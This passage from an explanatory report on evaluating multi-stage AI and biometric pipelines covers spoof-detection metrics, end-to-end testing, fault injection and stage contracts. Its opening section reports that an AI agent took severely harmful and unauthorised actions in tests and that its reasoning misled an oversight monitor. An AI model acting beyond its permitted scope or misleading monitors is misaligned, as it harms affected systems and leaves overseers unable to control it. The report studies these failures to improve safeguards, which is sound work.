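The false description can't be the whole explanation, because models that received it behaved differently. In Anthropic's simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs, compared with 31 percent for the newer Claude Opus 5. These rates don't predict behaviour in ordinary use, because the automated tester was trying to provoke such actions and the models were right that the environment was simulated. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions in a separate test with no misconfiguration, in which the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given it internet access.

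These findings come from Anthropic, which built the models and relied heavily on other language models to classify the results. It has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

A misconfigured scaffold also contributed to one of the four incidents by blocking the model's command to end its task. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 found that the task had become impossible and tried to end it, but the command failed. It tried to give up seven more times. In an experiment with the research model, Anthropic added a working way to end an impossible task without penalty. The model used this option within four turns in every run that started from the moment its target went offline.

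Reminders of the permitted scope also helped, but their effect faded quickly. When Anthropic inserted a reminder as the last message before a harmful action, Mythos 5 stopped in 90 percent of runs. It stopped in 55 percent when one turn separated the reminder from the action, and in 40 percent when three turns did. Without a reminder, it never stopped. Restoring a rule only after each compaction may therefore not be frequent enough. A scaffold could instead repeat critical rules at the end of the context on every turn.

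Summaries can carry forward a model's beliefs as well as its rules. The scaffold compacted Mythos 5's history twice during the incident. Anthropic later paused the record at different points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. The share of answers acknowledging that they might fell to almost zero after the first compaction and rose to about 40 percent after the second. One run is not enough to tell whether the summaries caused these changes.

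The false premise also weakened a later safeguard, a monitor that reviews an agent's actions and reasoning after the event. In Anthropic's test, the monitor flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's repeated statements that everything was simulated misled the monitor too. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the messages, actions and tool results, the monitor flagged about 50 percent. But removing the reasoning would not always help. In the research model's case, the monitor would probably have missed the incident if the model had not mentioned the harm in its reasoning. A monitor that also received a log of the network connections could check directly whether the agent had reached the internet.

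## Measuring the whole pipeline

A test of the whole pipeline measures the final outcome of each case, such as whether an impostor managed to open an account. This avoids having to combine figures from separate tests of each stage. It also costs more, and the result applies only to the configuration tested.

### How to run an end-to-end test

The tester first defines the harmful outcome at the point where the system's output reaches a user or changes something in the world. For the home voice assistant, this could be "a person in crisis does not hear the helpline number". A definition such as "the classifier misses a crisis message" would leave out everyone whose message never reached the classifier.

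The test then starts with raw inputs in the form the system receives in use. For the assistant, that means speech played aloud in a room with the television on. Typed messages would skip the wake-word detector and the transcriber, and audio files sent straight to the software would skip the microphone.

The tester fixes the list of cases before the run, and every case on it counts in the result. Suppose the assistant hears 400 crisis messages:

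| What happened | Messages |
|---|---|
| The wake-word detector did not respond | 36 |
| The transcriber returned no text | 8 |
| The classifier raised no flag | 25 |
| The classifier raised a flag, but the reply timed out | 3 |
| The assistant gave the helpline number | 328 |

The system succeeded in 328 of 400 cases, or 82 percent. If the tester had discarded the 47 cases in which the wake-word detector, the transcriber or the reply failed, the success rate would have been 328 of 353, or 93 percent. An end-to-end test is meant to measure those failures too.

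Harmless messages have to go through the same process. Otherwise an assistant that gave everyone the helpline number would get a perfect score.

Measuring success rates for subgroups requires enough cases in each group. If 50 of the 400 messages came from people over 75, and the assistant succeeded with 29 of them, its success rate for that group would be 58 percent, compared with 85 percent for everyone else. But with only 50 messages, the true rate for older people could plausibly be anywhere from 44 to 71 percent, so the test would show that there is a gap but not how large it is.

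### Technology, scenario and operational tests

Biometric testers distinguish three kinds of test, which the international standards series ISO/IEC 19795 covers. Technology tests run software on stored samples, while scenario tests process samples as they are captured from live volunteers (ISO/IEC, 2007). Operational tests measure a system in real use (ISO/IEC, 2012).

| Test | Input | What it can show | What it leaves open |
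|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | Stored samples | Which program does best on the same data | How often capture fails in use |
| Scenario | Volunteers in a staged setting | Error rates of the whole process, for people whose identity is known | How real users behave |
| Operational | Real users | Rejection rates and delays under real conditions | Whether each decision was correct |

Cook and colleagues used two of these, a scenario test of the kiosks and a technology test of face detectors on stored pictures.

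Operational tests are the most realistic but the hardest to interpret. As NIST's *ISO/IEC 19795 Biometric Performance Testing and Reporting* explains, the tester usually doesn't know whether a user's claim of identity is true. Suppose an airport gate rejects 4 percent of travellers. Impostors are so rare that the figure would look the same whether the gate stopped all of them or none. The 4 percent also includes people who stood in the wrong place or ignored the instructions. To estimate the error rates, staff would have to check some travellers' identities independently, including some the gate had accepted.

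These standards barely cover attackers. The 2006 edition of the series' first part excludes people who deliberately try to deceive the system, and the part on operational tests excludes vulnerability testing. A separate standard, ISO/IEC 30107, covers the detection of masks, recordings and other fakes, but Kinnunen, Lee and colleagues (2023) point out in *t-EER* that its scope explicitly excludes the security of the overall system. A product could therefore do well under all of these standards without anyone testing whether the complete system resists fraud. In March 2026, ISO/IEC listed the operational standard as due for revision.

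### One cost for two stages

Researchers in speaker verification have worked on this problem for years. A speaker verifier decides whether a caller's voice matches the account owner's. A recording or synthetic copy of the owner's voice can fool it, so many systems have a separate detector for such spoofs.

*t-DCF* (Kinnunen, Lee and colleagues, 2018) reports that the research challenge ASVspoof tested these detectors alone in 2015 and 2017, which let teams take part without experience of speaker verification. The challenge scored them by equal error rate (EER), the error rate at the threshold where the share of human speech a detector rejects equals the share of spoofs it accepts.

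But a good detector score didn't guarantee that the whole system worked well. A spoof that the detector misses does no harm if the verifier rejects it for sounding nothing like the account owner. The detector can also reject genuine customers, who contact a bank far more often than attackers do. Kinnunen and colleagues therefore proposed the tandem detection cost function (t-DCF), which scores the detector and the verifier together. ASVspoof adopted it as its main measure in 2019.

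The t-DCF considers three kinds of callers: genuine users, impostors who use their own voice, and attackers who use spoofed speech. Suppose the detector comes first and the verifier sees only what it passes on. The detector rejects a share *d* of human speech and passes a share *s* of spoofs. Of the calls it receives, the verifier rejects a share *v* of genuine users and accepts a share *i* of impostors and a share *a* of spoofs. If the two stages err independently for each kind of caller, the joint error rates are:

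Genuine users rejected = *d* + (1 − *d*) × *v*

Impostors accepted = (1 − *d*) × *i*

Spoofs accepted = *s* × *a*

If a detector passes 5 percent of spoofs and a verifier accepts 40 percent of those that pass, the system accepts 0.05 × 0.40, or 2 percent, of spoofs. If the detector rejects 2 percent of genuine users and the verifier rejects 3 percent of the rest, together they reject 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.03, or 4.94 percent. If the detector also passes 98 percent of impostors who don't use spoofs, and the verifier accepts 1 percent of those, the system accepts 0.98 × 0.01, or 0.98 percent, of these impostors.

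For each kind of caller, the t-DCF multiplies the prior (how common such callers are expected to be), the cost of an error and the joint error rate. It then adds up the three results. Kinnunen, Delgado and colleagues (2020), in *Tandem Assessment of Spoofing Countermeasures and Automatic Speaker Verification*, use an imaginary bank, for which accepting a fraudster costs ten times as much as rejecting a customer. With their priors and the error rates above, the calculation is:

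| Caller | Prior | Cost of an error | Error rate | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine user | 0.9405 | 1 | 0.0494 | 0.0465 |
| Impostor | 0.0095 | 10 | 0.0098 | 0.0009 |
| Attacker with spoofed speech | 0.0500 | 10 | 0.0200 | 0.0100 |
| Total | | | | 0.0574 |

About four fifths of the cost comes from rejecting genuine users, so accepting even fewer spoofs would lower it only a little. Without the detector, the total cost would be 0.229, so the detector is clearly worth having.

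If only 1 in 1,000 calls were a spoof, however, the total would be 0.050 with the detector and 0.035 without it, because the losses from rejected customers would exceed the fraud losses the detector prevented. The bank could set a more lenient threshold, but it would not learn that it needed to by testing the detector alone.

The priors are the weakest part of this method. Kinnunen and colleagues acknowledged in 2018 that nobody can determine how often spoofing attacks happen, because that would require detecting them all. A tester can at least report the cost under several priors.

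### Does joint scoring change the ranking?

Kinnunen and colleagues rescored the ten best detectors from each of the first two challenges, pairing every detector with the same verifier. Among the 2015 detectors, the one with the lowest EER, 1.57 percent, had a higher joint cost than the runner-up, which had an EER of 2.55 percent. This was true at all three spoof priors they tried, but the choice between the two hardly mattered. Their joint costs differed by at most 0.005, while having no detector gave a joint cost up to 0.24 higher than the runner-up's.

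The 2017 results changed more. With a spoof prior of 1 percent, the detector with the second-lowest EER fell to ninth place, and the one with the tenth-lowest rose to fourth. With a prior of 5 percent, the detector with the second-lowest EER ranked second again. The same detector came first throughout, so testing detectors on their own did find the best one that year.

Choosing the best detector and the best verifier separately can also give a worse pair. In 2023, Kinnunen and colleagues tested 15 combinations using the tandem equal error rate (t-EER). This is the error rate at the pair of thresholds where the system rejects the same share of genuine users as it accepts of impostors and of spoofs. The results for the best verifier, which had an EER of 0.39 percent, were:

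| Detector | Detector's own EER | t-EER with the best verifier |
|---|---|---|
| AASIST | 0.65% | 1.18% |
| Self-supervised model | 1.08% | 0.95% |

The self-supervised model scored worse on its own but worked better in combination. One likely reason is that a detector's EER measures its errors at only one threshold, while the pair may work best at another.

### When errors are not independent

The joint rates above assume that, for each kind of caller, the detector's errors don't depend on the verifier's. In 2020, Kinnunen and colleagues defended this assumption by arguing that the two stages do different jobs and are often built by different teams with different training data. Their main reason was practical, since it lets one organisation test the detector and another test the verifier. They acknowledged that the errors might still be related when both stages process the same calls.

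In their 2023 paper, the researchers measured the correlation between the two stages' scores. For genuine users, the correlations ranged from 0.06 to 0.32. For spoofs, they ranged from −0.40 to 0.37, depending on the pair of systems. For one pair, the correlation also varied between types of attack, from −0.12 to 0.47. The researchers nevertheless found that the joint results were consistent with those expected from the separate error rates.

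A mix of attacks can make the assumption false even if it holds for each attack separately. Suppose half the spoofs come from a good voice-cloning program. The detector passes 9 percent of these and the verifier accepts 70 percent. The other half come from a poor program, for which the rates are 1 percent and 10 percent. On average, the detector passes 5 percent of spoofs and the verifier accepts 40 percent, as in the earlier example, so the formula gives 2 percent. But the system accepts 6.3 percent of the good spoofs and 0.1 percent of the poor ones, or 3.2 percent overall.

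Calculating the rate separately for each type of attack would fix this error. Running both stages on the same calls and counting the accepted spoofs avoids the assumption altogether.

### Thresholds chosen after the test

Many published costs are the lowest that researchers found by trying every threshold on the test data. Researchers can find this minimum only because they know the right answers, whereas a bank has to choose its threshold beforehand.

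Kinnunen and colleagues showed in 2020 how much the cost can depend on the way the threshold is chosen. For one of the best detectors of synthetic and converted speech in the 2019 challenge, the cost was 0.037 with the best possible threshold and 0.326 with a threshold chosen on separate development data. For one of the best detectors of replayed recordings, the cost rose only from 0.0715 to 0.0718. The researchers suggest that the replay attacks were more alike because a single simulation method produced them all.

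Adjusting the scores beforehand can recover part of the loss. *WeDefense* (2026) tested spoofing detectors on data from the 2024 ASVspoof 5 challenge. Recalibrating the scores with development data reduced the detection cost at a preset threshold from 0.417 to 0.224 for one detector and from 0.887 to 0.723 for another. An end-to-end test should therefore use the same thresholds the product will use in service.

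### Measures for systems of any design

The t-DCF needs a separate score from each stage, but some newer systems produce only one score for both tasks. *a-DCF* (Shim, Jung and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposes a measure that works for any design. It uses the same priors and costs but takes the three error rates directly from the complete system's decisions, so it doesn't need the independence assumption as long as the complete system has processed the test calls.

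In one experiment, they placed a verifier in front of a spoofing detector and tried two thresholds for the verifier. The system's EER for telling account owners from impostors was 0.74 percent with the stricter threshold and 44.45 percent, close to guessing, with the lenient one. The lenient threshold let nearly all the impostors through, and the spoofing detector couldn't stop them because they were speaking in their own human voices.

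The main measures compare as follows:

| Measure | Scores it needs | Priors and costs | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EER | One stage's | None | Ignores the other stage |
| t-DCF | Both stages' | Chosen by the tester | Assumes independent errors |
| t-EER | Both stages' | None | Assumes independent errors and treats all error types as equally important |
| a-DCF | The whole system's | Chosen by the tester | Does not show which stage erred |

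ASVspoof 5 made the a-DCF its main measure for complete systems and kept the t-DCF and t-EER for systems with two separate stages (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, *ASVspoof 5*, 2024). The *WildSpoof Challenge Evaluation Plan* (2025) also uses the a-DCF, with the same priors.

Older measures remain in use. *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?* (November 2026) uses the 2019 form of the t-DCF so that its results can be compared with earlier ones. *ELEAT-SAGA* (2026) reports the a-DCF alongside an equal error rate that groups impostors and spoofs together. Shim and colleagues advise against that combined rate because it changes with the proportion of spoofs in the test data.

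How a system combines its stages also affects the result. In *Joint Optimization of Speaker and Spoof Detectors for Spoofing-Robust Automatic Speaker Verification* (2025), switching from a linear to a nonlinear formula for combining the detector's and verifier's scores cut the minimum a-DCF from 0.721 to 0.366. Testing the detector and verifier separately would not have revealed this.

### Estimating what a filter missed

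All these tests use calls whose correct classification is known, but the operators of a live service usually know this only for the items their filter flagged.

An elusion sample, a method known from legal document review, fills this gap with a random check of the items that the filter let pass. Suppose a filter has caught 4,000 truly harmful items and passed one million others. Reviewers check 3,000 of those and find 3 harmful ones:

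Estimated misses = 3 / 3,000 × 1,000,000 = 1,000

Estimated recall = 4,000 / (4,000 + 1,000) = 80%

Three misses are too few for a precise estimate. A standard 95 percent confidence interval from this sample puts the total number of misses between about 206 and 2,922, so recall, the share of harmful items the filter catches, could be anywhere from 58 to 95 percent.

A sample with no harmful items still puts an upper limit on the misses. If a share *p* of the passed items is harmful, the chance that a random sample of *n* items contains none is (1 − *p*)^*n*. This chance falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 3 / *n*, which explains the rule of three, the rule of thumb in Mansfield and Wayman. With no misses in 3,000 items, up to about 0.1 percent of the passed items, or 1,000 items, could still be harmful, so the sample shows only that recall is probably at least 80 percent.

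For the same filter, stronger claims need much larger samples:

| Items checked, none harmful | Recall is probably at least |
|---|---|
| 3,000 | 80% |
| 14,250 | 95% |
| 74,250 | 99% |

Reviewers' mistakes can matter as much as the sample size. If reviewers wrongly call 1 in 1,000 harmless items harmful, they will report about 3 misses in a sample of 3,000 even if the filter missed nothing. A second reviewer should therefore check every item the first calls harmful. Reviewers can also overlook harmful items. If they recognise only half of them, the true number of misses is about 2,000 and recall is 67 percent.

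An operator might try to save work by checking mainly the items that scored just below the filter's threshold. This gives a better estimate of the misses among those items but a worse one of the misses among items that scored far below the threshold. Suppose 50,000 of the million passed items were close to the threshold, and reviewers find 24 harmful ones in a sample of 1,500. That suggests about 800 misses in this group. If they check another 1,500 of the remaining 950,000 items and find no harmful ones, there could still be up to 1,900 misses in that group by the rule of three.

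The sample also has to come from an early enough stage. A voice assistant's transcripts don't show missed wake words, and sampling the original sound would mean recording private conversations. Volunteers who agree to be recorded are a better source for these cases, even if they don't represent all users.

### Prevalence estimates from online platforms

Some online platforms publish a related figure called prevalence, which is the share of what users see that breaks the rules. Meta has published such estimates for several kinds of forbidden content, and YouTube publishes a "violative view rate". Both companies draw random samples and have reviewers label them. They count views, so a forbidden video adds more to the figure when more people watch it.

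Prevalence measures how much forbidden material remains after every safeguard has acted, so it reflects failures at all stages. But it doesn't measure recall. If prevalence falls from 0.2 to 0.1 percent, the safeguards may have improved, or people may have posted less forbidden material. The estimate also depends on the platform's rules and reviewers.

AI companies could publish the same kind of figure for their models' answers, although reading a random sample of conversations raises privacy problems that watching public videos doesn't. For very rare harms, such as help with biological weapons, the sample would probably contain no cases.

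### What official guidance asks for

Guidance on AI safeguards supports testing the whole system, but only in general terms. NIST's voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) recommends that organisations demonstrate a system's performance under conditions similar to those in which they will use it. Testing a classifier on clean text would hardly meet that standard if the product feeds it transcripts of noisy speech.

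In *Principles for Evaluating Misuse Safeguards of Frontier AI Systems* (2025), the UK AI Security Institute recommends that developers first state what their safeguards must achieve, then gather evidence that the safeguards are sufficient and plan how to keep assessing them after release. This fits the end-to-end procedure well because a requirement to prevent misuse applies to the whole set of safeguards rather than to one classifier's score.

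The final draft of ISO/IEC 19795-1 (ISO/IEC, 2021) gives more detail on how to test biometric systems and report the results. It has sections on test size, uncertainty, failures to acquire, and reporting results across different factors. Developers of other pipelines could use the same headings.

### Cost, rare events and changing systems

End-to-end tests are expensive, especially when they need live people. To show that fewer than 1 in 1,000 spoofs gets through, a tester needs about 3,000 independent attacks with no successes. Showing this separately for six groups of users would take 18,000. Attacking ten voices 300 times each would not count as 3,000 independent attacks, because attacks on the same voice are likely to succeed or fail together.

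A developer can avoid much of this cost by saving raw recordings from one round of live tests and running them through the complete software after every change. New live tests are then needed mainly when the microphone, the camera or the instructions to users change. Tests of single stages are still useful for comparing many versions quickly, since they need less equipment and fewer people.

Testers need staged cases to measure rare harms, because waiting for real ones would take too long. The t-DCF takes error rates from a test set with many spoofs and sensibly applies a separate prior for how common spoofs are in actual use. But staged attacks include only methods that the testers already knew about or thought of.

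A more serious objection is that the results may not hold when conditions change, although tests of single stages have the same weakness. *Spoofing-Aware Speaker Verification via Wavelet Prompt Tuning and Multi-Model Ensembles* (2026) describes a complete system trained on the SpoofCeleb dataset. Its a-DCF was 0.0375 on that dataset's test data, but 0.32 and 0.40 on two ASVspoof-based datasets. That is still better than accepting or rejecting everyone, which scores 1, but no single figure describes how well the system works.

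Like the GSA study's combined error rate, an end-to-end result doesn't show what to repair unless the tester records the stage at which the system lost each case, as in the home assistant test. Even that record is incomplete, because the transcriber may have already garbled some of the 25 messages that the classifier didn't flag.

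## Tracing failures to a stage and checking stages in operation

To find out which stage of a pipeline to repair, developers can correct or deliberately damage one stage's output at a time. Once the system is in use, they can check whether each stage is getting the kind of input it needs.

### Replacing a stage's output with the right answer

Oracle substitution replaces one stage's output with the correct answer and leaves the rest of the pipeline unchanged. Choi and colleagues did this by giving a language model the true text of smart-home commands. Cook and colleagues also swapped stages, running three face detectors on two sets of pictures, but none of the detectors was an oracle.

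An early and thorough example comes from Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, who studied a program that writes captions for pictures. A detector listed words for what it found in the picture. A language model, which couldn't see the picture, turned the words into 500 possible captions, and a ranker chose the best one. The researchers paid online workers to correct each stage's output for 1,000 pictures, fed the corrections back into the system, and had workers rate the resulting captions:

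| Corrected stage | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| Word detector | 68.0% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
| Ranker | 73.6% |
| All three | 86.9% |

The system's designers had assumed improving the detector would help more than improving the ranker. All the corrections and ratings cost $1,850, probably much less than improving the wrong stage would have cost.

Workers correcting the language model's output could remove bad captions from its list but not write better ones, so the 59.3 percent may understate what a better language model could achieve. The ranker's result was also limited, because for about 19 percent of the pictures, most workers found no good caption among the ten they could choose from.

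The average change in results can understate how many answers an early stage damages, because some of its errors happen to improve other answers. In *VākQA* (2026), a test of spoken questions in Telugu, using automatic transcripts instead of the correct text worsened the results for 11.9 percent of questions and improved them for 4.8 percent. In one case, the transcriber got the word for ringworm wrong, and the language model gave the cause as heat instead of fungus.

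A later stage sometimes works better when an earlier stage makes errors. *The Impact of Automatic Speech Transcription on Speaker Attribution* (2025) reports that some programs that identify speakers from their words did better with error-filled automatic transcripts than with human ones. The errors may have helped the programs tell speakers apart.

### Dividing the credit between two stages

Suppose a crisis assistant has a system recall of 0.70. A perfect transcript would raise it to 0.85, a perfect classifier would raise it to 0.78, and both together would raise it to 1.00. The credit each stage gets depends on which one the developer repairs first:

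| Order of repair | Credit to the transcriber | Credit to the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Transcriber first | 0.85 − 0.70 = 0.15 | 1.00 − 0.85 = 0.15 |
| Classifier first | 1.00 − 0.78 = 0.22 | 0.78 − 0.70 = 0.08 |
| Average | 0.185 | 0.115 |

Each row adds up to 0.30, the whole improvement. Made separately, the two repairs add only 0.15 and 0.08, for a total of 0.23. The other 0.07 appears only when the developer makes both, for example because the transcriber garbled a message that the classifier would have missed even if it had been transcribed correctly. That 0.07 counts toward whichever repair comes second.

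Averaging over every possible order of correction gives the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint gain. Mei and Lin (2026) recommend it in *Attributing Forecast Gaps to Component Models in Complex Model Suites* for tracing errors in banks' forecasts of loan losses. In their example of why order matters, a company expects to sell 16 units at $2 but sells 10 at $1, so its forecast is $22 too high. Correcting the price first attributes $16 of the error to the price, while correcting the volume first attributes only $10 to it. Here, each overestimate is assigned more of the error when it is corrected first, because each increases the effect of the other.

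As stages are added, the number of possible repair orders grows faster than the number of tests. Five stages can be repaired in 120 orders but have only 32 combinations of repaired and unrepaired stages to test.

The average is a fair way to divide the blame, but a developer who can make only one repair should compare the gains from repairing each stage alone, which are 0.15 for the transcriber and 0.08 for the classifier. The remaining 0.07 requires both repairs. These figures assume perfect repairs. If the best transcriber on the market would achieve only a third of its possible gain, it would add about 0.05, and a moderately better classifier might add more.

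Failures in software agents are also hard to trace because the agents' steps involve chance. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) points out that rerunning an agent from an early step also reruns every later step. A harmless early step can therefore appear responsible for a failure when the rerun changed a later, decisive one. The paper's method holds different sets of steps as the agent originally took them, repeats the runs many times, and averages the results as Shapley values.

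### When a better stage makes the system worse

Later stages can come to depend on an earlier stage's errors. Suppose a transcriber writes sobs as "ha ha", and a classifier trained on its transcripts learns to treat "ha ha" in a sad sentence as a sign of distress. If a new transcriber correctly leaves the sobs out, the word error rate falls, but the classifier loses a useful cue and the assistant detects fewer people in crisis.

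Nushi and colleagues saw something similar with a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses. The caption got worse when workers removed a computer that the detector had wrongly listed. The language model assigned a low probability to a teddy bear in glasses and generated a caption about a person instead.

Retraining the later stages doesn't always solve the problem. In *Fixes That Fail*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) studied a system that detects cars using distances estimated from the images of two cameras. They installed a distance estimator with a lower average error and retrained the car detector to match, but the detector's average precision score still fell from 39.91 to 38.75. The new estimator was better for nearby objects but worse for distant ones, and most of the cars were far away.

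The same detector scored 68.06 with perfect distances. Oracle substitution would therefore have identified distance estimation as a stage worth improving, yet this improvement did harm. A developer still has to test the actual replacement in the whole system.

One pedestrian detector's score fell further, from 34.42 to 27.64. But when the researchers trained that detector only on pedestrians within 20 metres, the range they tested it on, the new estimator raised its score from 30.53 to 34.20. Here it was better to change the later stage's training and keep the improved estimator.

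### Damaging a stage deliberately

In fault injection, a tester corrupts one stage's output in a controlled way and measures the effect on the final outcome. For the crisis assistant, the tester could delete "don't" from transcripts, add a line from the television, or delete all the text. The tester would then count how many simulated users in crisis still hear the helpline number. This can reveal the effect of an error too rare to appear in an ordinary test.

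The tester also needs to know how often each fault occurs. Suppose a missing "don't" occurs in 1 percent of crisis messages and makes the assistant fail 60 percent of the affected users, while an added television line occurs in 10 percent of messages and makes it fail 10 percent of the affected users. The missing word then causes failures in 0.6 percent of all crisis cases, and the television line causes failures in 1 percent.

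Testers can look for faults even when they don't know the correct output. *SETA* (Chowdhury and D'Souza, 2026) changes the input in ways that shouldn't matter and checks whether each stage's output stays the same. For example, adding light fog to a picture shouldn't make a detector lose the objects in it. It then calculates how often each stage failed this check in runs where the system failed.

They warn against simply blaming the first stage that breaks a rule, because an earlier stage may have made an error that its own rule didn't cover. But their score is a correlation, so a stage that often receives bad input could score high without causing the failures.

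### The study of 150 incidents

Paul and Nandy collected 97 of their 150 incidents from the public reports and issue trackers of open-source projects, and 53 from companies' anonymised records. Each incident had to involve at least two interacting AI components and have a documented cause. It also had to have affected users or triggered an alert to the engineer on duty. The researchers sorted the incidents by where the failure began:

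| Category | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 38 | A search index is out of date |
| Generation | 31 | A language model invents claims when its passages are irrelevant |
| Tools | 29 | One slow external service delays every request |
| Orchestration | 28 | The system repeats a failed step endlessly |
| Integration | 24 | Two programs encode the same text differently |

In the eleven-day incident, rebuilding a search index changed how the system scaled its embeddings. About 40 percent of the top search results were then irrelevant, and answer quality, measured by F1 score, fell from 0.82 to 0.59. Every component check still passed because the checks covered things like speed, errors and uptime, but not whether the documents were relevant to the question.

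For their fault injection experiments, Paul and Nandy built a test system with six components. They injected 23 faults, one for each type of failure they had identified, and ran each fault 100 times with and without each defence:

| Defence | What it does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit breaker | Stops calling a component that keeps failing and uses a fallback | Failures reached 0.4 components on average, down from 3.8 |
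| Quality gate | Tests the quality of what one component passes to the next | Caught 73% of silent failures |
| Component isolation | Gives each component its own memory and connections | Failures affected 28% of simultaneous requests, down from 78% |
| Semantic validator | Tests whether an output makes sense, not just whether its format is right | Caught 81% of errors that had passed format checks |
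| Typed interface | Enforces a fixed data format between components | Prevented 92% of integration failures |

The quality gate after the search stage required an average similarity score of at least 0.62 for the retrieved documents. In another incident, a mismatched index had lowered this score from 0.78 to 0.41, and nobody noticed for nine days. The gate would have caught that fault immediately. It would probably not help the user who takes lithium, because ten passages about ibuprofen and back pain closely match the question and would score high.

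Systems with at least three of the defences recovered from failures in 8.4 minutes on average, compared with 28.7 minutes for systems with only basic monitoring. Paul and Nandy acknowledge that the comparison is weak because many real systems already retry failed steps automatically. The effect of a single defence is also unclear, because the paper states that no single defence addresses more than 40 percent of the failure types, while Paul and Nandy's conference slides give 40 percent as the largest reduction in recovery time.

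A system that recovers from a fault in eight minutes may still give someone a dangerous drug dose in the first minute, so recovery time doesn't measure safety. Recovery times of minutes also don't represent the silent failures in the real incidents, which took days to detect. A safety test could inject the same faults and count the harmful answers that reach users.

### How far a disturbance spreads

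Small changes in one stage's output can grow or shrink as they pass through a pipeline. *QUIVER* (Nilayam and Nayak, 2026) measures this by running the same question several times and recording every stage's output. Language models give slightly different outputs even at settings meant to prevent it, so repeated runs provide small changes to study without anyone having to introduce them.

For each pair of runs, the researchers calculate how much each stage's output changed. A changed category counts as 1 and an unchanged one as 0. For a set of documents, the change is the share that the two sets don't have in common. For two connected stages, they then calculate:

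Sensitivity = average of (change in the later stage's output / change in the earlier stage's output)

If a query changes by 0.2 and the search results change by 0.4, the ratio is 2. An average ratio above 1 means that the later stage amplifies changes, and one below 1 means that it dampens them. Multiplying these average ratios, or sensitivities, along a path estimates the overall effect. In one commercial system, the estimated sensitivity between the stage that rewrites the user's query and the stage that writes the answer was 0.356, and the measured value was 0.366.

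An average can hide rare but large effects. Between the query rewriter and the search in the same system, the average ratio was 1.13 but the median was 0.65, because most changes shrank while a minority grew a lot. Nilayam and Nayak therefore also measure how much more often the later output changes when the earlier one has changed. For these two stages the difference was 99.4 percentage points, so almost any change to the query altered the search results.

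A small change can also send a request down a different path, such as one that skips the search. The path differed in 12.9 percent of comparisons between ordinary repeated runs, and in 37.5 percent when the researchers swapped the rewriter's instructions. The increase is probably exaggerated, because they made the swap on questions that were already close to taking another path. In the crisis assistant, a similar change could cause a message to skip the classifier.

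The measurements led to some practical repairs. In a second commercial system, the output of the stage that reordered search results varied most between runs, but this had little effect on the answers. The team removed the stage and found no loss of quality. In the first system, engineers had doubled the number of retrieved passages from 10 to 20 without updating the expected answers used for testing, so several stages looked worse than they were.

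QUIVER measures how much outputs change, not how much harm the changes cause. Two replies can be equally safe even if they use completely different words, while one flipped crisis flag can leave somebody without help. The method can also miss a stage that makes the same error every time, such as a face detector that never finds a certain person's face, because the stage would look perfectly stable.

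### Contracts between stages

*Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2026) defines an assume-guarantee contract as a pair (*A*, *G*), where *A* is what a stage assumes about its inputs and *G* is what it guarantees about its outputs whenever *A* holds. Earlier stages have to make *A* true. In an example from *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026), an agent assumes that a policy service supplies valid authorisation and guarantees that refunds stay within the authorised limit. A separate program checks the contract while the agent works.

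For the home assistant, the contracts could look like this, with invented thresholds:

| Stage | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Transcriber | A complete recording of audible English speech | The user's words as text, with a confidence score |
| Crisis classifier | A complete transcript with a confidence of at least 0.80 | A flag on at least 95 percent of crisis messages |
| Language model | The transcript, and either a flag or a note that the check was unreliable | The helpline number in every reply to a flagged message |

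A runtime check sits between the transcriber and the classifier. Suppose a user mumbles and the transcript's confidence is only 0.55. The system could then do the following:

1. The check records that the classifier's assumption doesn't hold.
2. The classifier reads the transcript anyway, and if it flags a crisis, the assistant gives the helpline number.
3. If there is no flag, the assistant doesn't take this as a sign that the user is safe. It explains that it didn't hear properly and asks the user to repeat the message.
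4. If the next transcript is also unclear, or the user doesn't answer, the assistant gives the helpline number.

Some people who mumble about the weather will hear a helpline number they don't need, but this is a minor drawback because the number will also reach people who do need it.

The check is only as reliable as the confidence score. *From Text Metrics to Model Internals* (2026) used three of the signals Whisper uses to judge its output to detect the text it invents, with an F1 score of only 23.6 percent. *Identifying and Calibrating Overconfidence in Noisy Speech Recognition* (2025) examines wrong tokens that Whisper assigns a confidence of 0.7 or more. A missing "don't" is even harder to catch, because a word that isn't in the transcript has no score. If the wake-word detector doesn't respond, there is no transcript to check.

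The classifier's guarantee is also a statistical claim about many messages, so checking a single message cannot confirm it. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes contracts for such components as records of assumptions and intended properties, not as formal guarantees in themselves.

Even a correct average may not apply to a particular home. Suppose the classifier catches 98 percent of crisis messages from quiet rooms and 80 percent of those from rooms with a television on. If 90 percent of messages come from quiet rooms, its recall is 96.2 percent, which meets the contract. If only half do, its recall is 89 percent. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, therefore give each component a separate guarantee for each situation and update it with data from actual use. They suggest that one component's guarantees could serve as evidence for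 the next component's assumptions, but they tested only single components.

A high rate of compliance can also be misleading. In logic, "if *A*, then *G*" is true whenever *A* is false, so a stage can't break its contract when its input violates the contract's assumptions. *ScenicProver* (2025) uses this definition to calculate the probability that a component satisfies its contract. Suppose 30 percent of transcripts are too unclear to meet the assumptions, and the classifier judges 90 percent of the rest correctly. It satisfies its contract in 93 percent of cases (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.90), but it correctly judges a usable transcript in only 63 percent. Developers should therefore also report how often the assumptions fail.

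Keeping a contract doesn't ensure a good outcome. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) gives the example of an agent whose recorded payment is within its budget, although the service may have charged additional fees. Similarly, the home assistant can put the helpline number in every flagged reply without anyone knowing whether the user heard it.

### When no supplier sees the whole chain

Different companies often run different stages. Neumann and Singh argue that each company typically sees and controls only its own part, so nobody can observe how all the parts interact. In their workplace chatbot example, each supplier could plausibly show that its part worked. The database added real messages to the employee's remark, the crisis detector flagged combined text that looked serious, and the language model followed the crisis plan it received.

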